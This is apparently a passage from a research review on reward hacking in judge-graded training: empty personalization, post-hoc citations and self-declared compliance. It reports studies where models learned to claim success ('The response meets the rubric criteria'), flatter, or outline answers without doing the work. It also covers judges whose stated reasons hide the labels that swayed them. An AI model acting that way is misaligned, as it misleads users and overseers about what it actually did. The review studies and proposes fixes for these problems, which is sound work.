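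The full benchmark does reward adaptation. The best method used a classifier trained to predict a user's preference from their earlier prompts. With Qwen3.5-27B, its replies won 1.79 times for every loss against generic ones. When the researchers told the model the user's true preference, its replies won 2.88 times for every loss.

Random preferences work for matters of style, where an enthusiastic person might like almost anything, but not for facts with obvious consequences. A benchmark in which vegetarians were as likely to want steak as risotto would penalize an assistant for sensibly taking into account that a user is vegetarian. For such facts, testers still need to change the fact and compare the recommendations.

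### Judges and people on the same replies

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues compared model judges with human annotators. Five models wrote replies using facts about real users that most of the annotators had marked as relevant to the prompt. Three annotators and the same five models then compared each personalized reply with a generic one, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalized), with 3 as neutral.

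People rated 54.6 percent of the personalized replies at 3 or below, meaning no better than the generic version. Their average rating was slightly above neutral, so personalization helped a little overall. Every model judge gave a higher average rating than people did.

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
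| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

The paper describes the open-weight judges' correlations as very low, which fits Gemma and Qwen but not the figure it lists for Llama. The annotators' correlation with one another was only 0.33, so the judges' low correlations partly reflect people's disagreement about personalization.

To find out whether judges reward explicit mentions, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mark which replies named a fact about the user. On average, humans rated replies with a mention only 0.03 higher than replies without one. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 lower, so Claude penalized mentions that people didn't mind. Some of the three open-weight judges rated replies with a mention higher.

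A preference for mentions can't fully explain why the model judges overrated personalized replies, because GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't favor mentions and both still gave higher average scores than people did.

Models that rewarded mentions more as judges also tended to mention facts more in their own replies. The rank correlation was 0.90, but it rests on only five models. The two rankings were identical except for one pair of neighbors. Of the 120 ways to order five models, five match a given ranking at least this closely, so chance would produce such a match about 4 percent of the time. The figure is 8 percent if an equally strong negative correlation would also have counted as a finding.

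Self-preference could also explain the pattern. Claude named a fact in only 5 percent of its own replies, so the replies without mentions include nearly all of Claude's. If Claude as a judge preferred its own way of personalizing for any reason, such as tone or length, it would appear to penalize mentions, while the same bias in a judge that mentioned facts often would appear to reward them. Ye and colleagues found some self-preference in their older judges, five of which scored their own answers higher than the other judges did. Adding only the phrase "given your interest in machine learning" to replies that lacked a mention would separate the two explanations.

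The gap could be wider in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues gave the assistants only facts that people considered relevant. Each annotator marked about 20 percent of the facts as relevant to a prompt, while the five models marked 40 to 60 percent. One small model, Qwen3-4B, marked being "a creative individual" as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. A judge that applies a standard this loose may give credit for a mention that most people would find pointless.

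### When a judge's reasons leave out the cue

Many judges explain their verdicts, and these explanations might reveal whether citations or flattery influenced them. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether such explanations are reliable, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The judges chose between two answers to a question or between two short stories. After the texts, the prompt stated who had supposedly written each one, or when. The researchers then swapped these labels and asked again.

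GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 percent of the time when the prompt attributed it to a human expert and the second to an unknown source. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 44 percent of the time. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons, which referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness. The labels were part of the context, so GPT-4o used context without showing that it had.

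Each condition had only 100 pairs, so many of the smaller shifts could be chance, though an 18-point shift is unlikely to be. The researchers rank the labels in the order expert, human, language model, unknown, but some steps in that ranking are based on shifts of 3 to 7 points.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows some of the more informative results. A positive shift means the judge favored the text labeled as new, or as written by an educated or Black writer.

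| Label | Judge | Task | Shift in verdicts | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | Explanations | 30 points | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | Explanations | 32 points | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated writer | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Black or white writer | Qwen3-235B | Explanations | −3 points | 46% |

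Qwen3-235B often mentioned the date in its reasons when it compared explanations. The date can be a fair consideration for explanations, since one from 1950 may be outdated, but it is harder to defend as a reason to prefer one story to another. Across all the labels and judges, the average shift was larger for stories than for explanations (23 points versus 18), but a smaller share of the reasons mentioned the label (2 percent versus 10).

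The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Qwen3-235B mentioned the writer's ethnicity in nearly half of its reasons, but swapping the labels had almost no net effect on its verdicts. The measure compares only how often the judge chose the first text overall, so some verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and canceled out. Gender labels also had little net effect, and no judge mentioned them.

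The prompt may have encouraged the omissions. Under its instructions, the judge had to consider correctness and clarity and give its choice before a brief explanation, so the explanation could not influence the choice. A judge that had to write its reasons first might mention more of the cues, or it might just write a longer argument for the text with the better label.

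## Finding out whether training produced the display

Some model judges wrongly give higher scores to responses that claim success or mention the user. When such a judge supplies the reward during training, an assistant can get a higher reward by claiming success, whether or not it did the work.

In an invented example, an assistant has to follow an instruction. It succeeds 60 percent of the time when it tries and never when it doesn't. A judge credits 95 percent of successes, whatever the reply says. It credits 70 percent of failures when the reply claims success, but only 10 percent when the reply makes no claim. A credited reply earns a reward of 1, and any other reply earns 0. The table shows the average rewards.

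| | No claim of success | Claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| No real attempt | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Real attempt | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61 | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85 |

Claiming success pays in both rows. Trying also pays in both columns, but the claim cuts the gain from a real attempt from 0.51 to 0.15. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *s* the share of successes that the judge credits and *f* the share of failures it credits, the gain from trying is

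$$p\,(s - f)$$

and the claim shrinks it by raising *f* from 0.10 to 0.70.

Training can produce the display without the assistant understanding any of this. A common training algorithm samples several replies to the same prompt and makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. Once nearly every reply contains the claim, a real attempt raises the score by only 0.15 instead of 0.51, and measuring the smaller gap equally reliably takes about twelve times as many graded replies. Some training schemes also deduct points for long replies. If the extra text in a real attempt loses more than 0.15 points, the claim alone scores highest.

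### Replies that announce their own success

He, Li and colleagues (2025) give an early report of this behavior in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, with another copy of the model as the judge. A reply scored 1 if the judge marked every rubric criterion as met, and 0 otherwise. Early in the project, the model began adding sentences such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge.

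The researchers then fine-tuned the judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one of which was that the reply be free of artifacts such as verbose self-evaluation. They also compared replies from models trained with and without the new criteria. In one case, a teacher asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The two models wrote similar jokes, but the one trained without the criteria followed each joke with a note listing the requirements that joke met. It then assured the teacher that the jokes fit the request, revised one of them and printed the whole set several more times.

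Most of those notes were accurate. The joke described as mentioning the number 5 and a carrot did mention both, so the model had followed the instructions and the note mainly made the reply longer. The comparison is useful because the two models had different rewards, but He and colleagues give only examples, so it doesn't show how often such notes appeared.

Wang and colleagues measured the frequency of such claims in small models from the Qwen2.5 family, trained on science questions from a collection called RubricHub. All the criteria in these rubrics have positive weights, so nothing in the reward deducts points for a false claim. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave its verdicts without explanations. The researchers compared two training routes:

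1. *Imitation first.* A larger model saw each question and its rubric and wrote complete replies, with instructions to maximize the score. The small model learned to reproduce those replies, then trained on the judge's rewards.
2. *Feedback first.* The small model wrote its own replies. At each word, the larger model, which again saw the rubric, supplied the probabilities it would have given to the possible next words, and the small model moved toward them. It then trained on the same judge's rewards.

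The small model never saw the rubric on either route. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a program flagged replies containing phrases that mentioned the rubric or said the reply was correct. The judge then regraded those replies, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

| | Imitation first | Feedback first |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
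| Original average score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system. The imitation-first model wrote that "a specific answer is provided that covers the full required derivation" and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks. The feedback-first model wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

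Since only flagged replies could lose points, the imitation-first model's flagged replies lost about 0.57 points each on average. For 41.2 percent of the prompts, the judge had originally given full marks to all eight of this model's sampled replies. The training algorithm learns from differences between replies to the same prompt, so it could no longer learn from the rubric on those prompts.

The feedback-first model's steady score is weak evidence about most of the replies, because regrading 1.7 percent of them could lower the average by at most 0.017. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded every reply to a fixed set of test questions, with instructions to ignore empty claims. The feedback-first model led by only 0.829 to 0.815 when the small model had 7 billion parameters, and by 0.735 to 0.682 when it had 3 billion. Either GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for empty claims, or the replies it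 graded contained fewer of them than the training replies did. The detailed analysis also covers only the science questions, although the researchers trained models on health and research questions too.

Claims of compliance became more common as the imitation-first model trained on the rewards, which suggests that the rewards encouraged them. But the same judge and reward produced almost no such claims on the other route, at least within 600 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small model copied some of these claims from the larger model's replies, and that the rewards then reinforced them. The larger model had been told not to mention the rubric, so this explanation requires that its replies either broke that instruction or contained vaguer claims.

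A second run supports this mixed explanation. The researchers asked the larger model for a complete answer and dropped the instruction to maximize the score. The small model then learned a different shortcut, telling the reader what an answer should contain. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it said to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, but did neither. The judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, a program was flagging 42.6 percent of replies as outlines, although some may have been legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

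Changing the examples therefore changed the kind of shortcut, and the judge rewarded both kinds. To separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the judge's rewards, researchers could delete every claim of compliance from the example replies and repeat the same reinforcement learning.

### Adding a known bonus to the reward

Another way to test whether a reward causes a display is to build the reward in deliberately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this with a training setup called CHERRL, in which a second judge adds a bonus for one chosen feature:

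$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary score} + 0.5\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 if not. The researchers trained the model Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health tasks, with a separate run for each feature and comparison runs without a bonus. One of the features was self-praise, including declarations that the reply met the requirements. The others were particular words, a fixed format and warm closing phrases.

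The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the step when the bonus had raised the average reward by about 0.1 and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring replies. An increase of that size means about a fifth of replies were earning the bonus. Self-praise reached this point at step 478 on the instruction-following tasks and step 460 on the health tasks. The table shows the model's scores on a separate test of each skill.

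| Model | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The bonus left the model worse at both tasks than it was before training. This meets even the stricter definition of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while true performance falls.

These runs are the clearest evidence that rewarding claims of compliance can produce them. The researchers chose the half-point bonus, which is large, so the runs don't show how large a bonus ordinary judges give. The researchers also tested only one small model.

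Two of the eight runs with a bonus showed no reward hacking. One rewarded warm closings on instruction-following tasks, and the other rewarded the fixed format on health tasks. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced these features to begin with, so the algorithm would have had little to reinforce.

Self-praise was slow to spread even though it was easy to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for it directly, the model complied 95 percent of the time. They explain the delay with an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, before any hacking began:

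$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature in successful replies}}{\text{odds of the feature in unsuccessful replies}}$$

For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 on instruction-following tasks and 0.57 on health tasks. If 20 percent of unsuccessful replies contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 would mean only about 12 percent of successful ones did. Training for success would therefore have discouraged self-praise at first. Features with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 took hold much sooner, between steps 68 and 116.

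Six runs are too few to establish a general rule. But if the pattern holds, a display should become common faster during training when it already tends to accompany good answers. Citations may be one example, since assistants often have more to cite when a search goes well.

### How false credit grows under ordinary judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers didn't build in a bonus. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same replies. The measure of false credit is

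$$F = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, *F* is 50 percent. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as false only if every panel model rejects it.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
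|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the result on medical questions was nearly the same for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The share of false credits can rise even if their number doesn't. Suppose 39 of 100 new credits are false at first. If false credits stay at 39 while genuine ones fall from 61 to 21 because the model has less left to learn, the share reaches 65 percent. But the researchers found that the number of false credits also increased during training. On a separate health test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, so its quality was also getting worse.

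The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in 53,447 cases of false credit, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error:

- In 36.0 percent, the judge accepted part of a criterion that had several parts.
- In 34.6 percent, it credited something that the reply had only implied or had left out.
- In 29.4 percent, it accepted something related to the criterion in place of the exact point required.

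The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the kinds of error occurred in similar proportions. The last kind of error is closest to rewarding display. A judge that checks only for the right topic might accept "Since you're a teacher with busy mornings" as advice adapted to a teacher. But these categories don't separate empty mentions or claims of compliance from other faults. The study therefore shows that training can increase false credit, but not how much of the increase came from display.

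It also helps explain the results of Wang and colleagues. On science questions, the researchers found that 31.0 percent of verdicts from Qwen3-30B-A3B were false credits, compared with 19.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 5.5 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a relative of the judge that Wang and colleagues used for training, and GPT-4o-mini was their second judge. The two Qwen judges differ in design, but the training judge may well have been lenient from the start.

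A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three panel models compared the trained model's replies with the original model's. They chose the trained model's replies on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4 percent without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

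One likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6 percent required the judge to check that a statement was true or that something was absent. If a rubric awards points for "acknowledges the user's budget", a reply can earn them with the phrase "keeping to your 30-euro limit", even if the limit had no effect on the advice. A better judge would give the same points, because the rubric rewards the display.

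### Other explanations for the display

Rewards are only one possible cause. Each of the main alternatives predicts that the display will change when the tester changes something else.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing | Test the model before any training on instructions or grades | The display is already common |
| Examples used in fine-tuning | Remove the display from the examples but keep the reward | The display becomes rarer |
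| Requests in the prompt | Remove the request | The display becomes rarer |
| Over-eager retrieval | Give the same model only relevant items | Empty mentions become rarer |
| Inability to do the task | Make the task easier | Use rises to match the display |

A model could have picked up the display from human text, since people often write an argument first and look for sources afterward. But most studies start with models already trained to follow instructions, so they can't show whether the display was there before that training. The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested misattributed citations about as often as their base model, but that model had already had such training. Qwen3-4B produced some self-praise in the first 60 steps of the CHERRL runs, before reward hacking began. The bonus made the self-praise more common, but the runs don't show where it came from.

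Prompts can produce a display without further training. Spohn and colleagues greatly raised a judge's personalization score just by telling a model to write as if it knew the user. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt required a citation in every sentence, so even a model that answered from memory had to attach one. A developer who finds too many mentions of the user should therefore check the system prompt first. But training still affects how a model responds to a prompt. A request to personalize may explain why the model tries to do so, while its training explains why it names a hobby instead of changing its advice.

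Studies of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them, show one way to compare these causes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three possible sources of inappropriate agreement, in which an assistant fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

They first looked at human preferences in three datasets. The preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where the user was right.

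They then tested rubrics based on 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen from a large list because they seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing it and the other emphasizing its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric still rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.88 percent of the time, compared with 36.93 percent for those trained on the opposites. For all 20 values, the model trained to emphasize the value had the higher rate, and the average gap had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. For 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

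Putting a short profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, with individual increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4. Someone else's profile had little effect.

| Possible source | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Preferred reply more agreeable or less agreeable | 1.5–10.6 points |
| Judge's rubric | Value emphasized or its opposite | 2.95 points |
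| Profile in the prompt | User's profile or none | 6.97 points |

These figures don't show how the three causes rank. The preference data measure all agreement, appropriate or not, while the other two rows measure failures to correct the user. The rubric experiment used one small model, and its effect was still growing when training stopped. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that researchers can look for the same behavior at several stages instead of assuming it began at one. To study display, researchers could count empty mentions in human-preferred replies, in models trained with different rubrics, and in replies with and without a profile.

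Retrieval can also change the number of mentions without changing the model. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the same model was much more prone to excessive personalization with one memory system than with a simpler one. But retrieval doesn't fully explain why a model mentions an irrelevant fact that it could have ignored.

Inability to do a task and a reward for claiming success can reinforce each other. In the invented example, a real attempt adds 0.25*p* to the reward of a reply that claims success, where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. That is 0.15 if attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, but only 0.05 if they succeed 20 percent of the time. On harder tasks, the reward therefore encourages the assistant less to try, and its score depends more on the claim.

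Sometimes inability is easy to rule out. Several models in Shin's experiments skipped a procedure they had promised to follow, but followed it when the prompt explicitly banned the shortcut. By contrast, a model that restates eight instructions and follows six may have tried to follow all of them.

### One habit or several?

Citing a source, restating a rule and mentioning the user are all easy for a grader to see. A model might therefore learn a general habit of showing attention, in which case rewarding citations would also lead to more mentions of the user. The three behaviors could also be separate habits, each with its own causes and remedies.

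A transfer experiment could help distinguish these possibilities. Starting from the same model, researchers would train five copies:

1. One earns a bonus for citations.
2. One earns a bonus for restating instructions.
3. One earns a bonus for mentioning facts about the user.
4. One earns a bonus for longer replies.
5. One earns no bonus.

Researchers would then test every copy for all three displays on new questions, and use counterfactual tests to find out which displays were empty. They need the copy trained for length because longer replies have more room for citations, restatements and mentions. Suppose empty mentions of the user appear in 10 percent of replies without a bonus, 14 percent with the length bonus and 25 percent with the citation bonus. If the length and citation copies write replies of similar length, length can't explain about 11 points of the citation copy's increase.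 Increases like this across all three displays would suggest a shared habit. If each bonus raised only the display it rewarded, the habits would be largely separate.

The closest existing experiment studied other behaviors. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers trained a model to exploit its reward in one area and then tested it in others. Training it to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although the training had not rewarded sycophancy. Training it to be sycophantic raised its gaming of coding tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

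Some of these habits were more closely related than others. A detector trained to recognize either sycophancy or excessive length also detected the other fairly well, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Transfer to or from coding tasks was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. Training against sycophancy also cut the average reply from 347 to 178 tokens, and training against length lowered sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 percent. Citing, restating and mentioning the user are also features of the text that a grader reads, so some transfer among them is plausible.

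Other studies support transfer, either between coding tasks or beyond coding. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on one coding task also cheated on two standard programming benchmarks, though less often on the harder one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) altered models' internal activity. Adjustments developed on coding tasks also reduced reward hacking on 400 questions in ordinary language. Pushing a model's activity toward reward hacking made characters in its stories lie more often when they had something to lose by answering a question honestly.

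That link with dishonesty may not apply equally to every display. An assistant that claims to have checked every file when it hasn't is making a false statement. But an assistant that begins a recommendation with "Since you're vegetarian" can be saying something true, even if it would have recommended the same thing to anyone. Training that discourages lying might therefore reduce false claims of checking without affecting remarks like the one about being vegetarian.

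The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a local shortcut can develop into a general tendency to pursue whatever the evaluator makes easiest to optimize. The transfer between coding and sycophancy fits this argument, but it doesn't show that the tendency includes these three displays.

Comparisons between existing models hint that restating rules and mentioning facts about the user are separate habits. Claude models produced most of the cases Vasileva found in which restating a rule broke it, while GPT models produced none. Yet in tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named facts about the user less often than any of the other four models, including GPT-5.4. The evidence is weak because the tasks and model versions differed, but a tester who finds that an assistant rarely mentions the user shouldn't assume that it also avoids empty restatements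 or citations.

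## Changing graders and training so that use is rewarded

A developer who finds empty citations, promises or mentions of the user can change how the judge grades replies, what earns a reward in training, or what instructions the finished assistant receives. Grading is the place to start, because training amplifies grading mistakes.

### Requiring evidence for each mark

The judge can quote the text that meets each criterion and ignore a reply's claims about itself, as Wang and colleagues' judge did when regrading suspicious replies. But quoting only helps if the criterion is specific. For example, the phrase "Keeping to your 30-euro limit" wouldn't satisfy the criterion "recommends a container that costs less than 30 euros".

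*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) measured how far judges' marks depend on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 replies that had each earned a mark for some criterion, deleting everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the mark 82.0 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the judges gave the mark 93.1 and 95.0 percent of the time. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than deleting filler did. Some of the surviving marks may be fair, if the edits left part of the content behind. In another case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric required the assistant to ask where the patient lived. The judge gave the mark to a reply that only noted that guidelines differ by region.

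Their remedy has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required information or action is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfied},\ \text{present},\ \text{supported})$$

A reply that only claims to comply should fail the presence check. A reply that gives the wrong sample size for a study passes that check but fails the satisfaction check. Fan and Yoon also train on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether a patient is 40 or 60, with a separate rubric for each prompt. An assistant that gives both patients the same advice loses points wherever the right advice depends on age, so this part of the method comes close to rewarding the use of context.

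On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical abstracts, the full method beat standard training with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models. It beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one run per method. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on a set of hard health questions and by 2.6 on questions about dental X-rays. The researchers kept the paired prompts in every version, so how much the pairs contribute is unknown. The method also takes more work than an ordinary rubric, since someone has to build the pairs and the judge has to give three scores instead of one.

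A stronger judge gives less false credit under the same rubric, but it costs more and will still reward display if the rubric does. A developer who can't afford one can at least stop training before the damage grows. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a stopping signal that needs no judge. The model writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less probable those replies become when they remove the rubric. As this gap shrinks, the model is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four training runs, the signal closely followed the scores of a panel of stronger judges (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's scores kept rising until about the end of training.

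### Stopping easy criteria from making up for a missing one

When a reward is a weighted sum of criteria, an assistant can miss the most important one and make up the points on easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the result for a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions. The researchers tracked *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria never used in training, such as not burying an emergency referral in other text. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

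The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and had the judge regrade them. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming an item without analyzing it closely resembles mentioning a user's job without adapting the advice. A developer could therefore run the same check on a personalization rubric in an afternoon.

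Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its weight only if the reply meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the criteria hold independently, a small increase in the probability of meeting criterion *i* raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\text{weight of the group}}{\text{total weight}} \times \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

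where *p* is the probability of meeting each of the other criteria in the group. An easy criterion is worth little when the rest of its group usually fails.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
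| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In medicine, ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. Letting the judge read the whole checklist and give a single score worked about as well without regrouping the criteria, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. In science, only ProRubric's rewritten groups helped much.

Neither method restored appropriateness to its starting level, and ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. A model that simply imitated a published set of good replies scored higher than both on appropriateness, at 66.3, with similar coverage, but it lost 5 to 6 points on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science.

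Grouping can also backfire if one of the criteria rewards replies for mentioning context even if they don't use it. In the coffee rubric, adapting the advice to the user is one of three criteria and carries 2 of the 10 points, which a lenient judge awards for the phrase "since you're a teacher with busy mornings". Under a weighted sum, the phrase always adds 0.2 to the reward. If all three criteria are in one group, the phrase adds the entire reward to a reply that meets the other two and nothing to any other reply. If 60 percent of replies meet the other two, it adds 0.6 on average, three times as much as under the weighted sum. A developer should fix such a criterion before grouping it with others.

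In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for bad rubric criteria before training starts. One model writes replies that pass the whole rubric but contain a serious defect, and another revises the rubric until they fail. Under one rubric, a reply that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubrics identified the better of two replies 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best existing method. The search only counts defects that substantially reduce quality, so it would probably miss a needless remark about teaching in otherwise good advice about coffee.

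### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria unchanged but remove a random share of them from the reward at each training step. They remove the same criteria for every reply to a prompt so that the scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion then earns no reward on the steps when that criterion is removed. The judge already marks all the criteria in one call, so the method requires no extra judge calls.

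GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, regraded the replies. The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B late in training, with about half the criteria dropped.

| Measure | Health, all criteria | Health, half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the stronger judge | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
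| Criteria credited only by the weaker judge | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropping 60 percent of the criteria on the health questions lowered the score to 27.7, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer.

Dropout mostly helps when a developer trains for too long. On the health questions, the ordinary run scored 31.2 at its best checkpoint, compared with the dropout run's later average of 30.1. On the science questions, the corresponding scores were 67.5 and 57.4. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have helped more than dropout, but finding that checkpoint requires a stronger judge or a signal such as the probability gap described above.

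Chance may also account for some of the gains. Yang and colleagues ran only one dropout setting twice, using a smaller model on the health questions. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and the run without dropout averaged 23.2.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Removing them as a pair raises that to half. This version, called block dropout, scored 0.8 points higher on health and 1.5 higher on science with the 8-billion-parameter model.

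Dropout seems poorly suited to removing a phrase that takes no effort to add. According to the researchers' derivation, dropout multiplies a behavior's average advantage by a constant and mainly makes it noisier, so seven words about teaching would still raise the reward on average. The experiments also show little about citations, because replies met less than 1 percent of the citation criteria with or without dropout.

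### Rewarding citations that affect the answer

Developers can reward a citation for its format, for pointing to a source that supports the statement, or for pointing to one that influenced it. Rewarding format alone does little to make citations faithful. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite the relevant cells. Removing the part of the reward that scored faithfulness lowered one model's faithfulness score from 0.977 to 0.117, while its answers stayed about as accurate. The model still cited real cells in the right format, but its choice of cells was essentially random.

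*DR Tulu* (2025), a training method for deep-research systems, adds a reward for citations that support their claims. A model judge decides whether the cited passages support each claim fully, partly or not at all. Random citations would score badly, but a correct post-rationalized citation would get full marks.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward influence. For a statement *r*, a context *C* and a set of cited sentences *E*, the reward is

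$$\log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the cited sentences alone are enough for the model to produce the statement. The second is low if the model is unlikely to produce it without those sentences. The model generates up to ten citations for each statement, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Training then teaches the model to prefer that citation to its original one.

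On a benchmark of long documents, a combined measure of citation quality rose from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100, and answer accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o scored the citations by whether they supported the statements, so the result shows that a reward for influence can produce more correct citations, but not how many of them were faithful.

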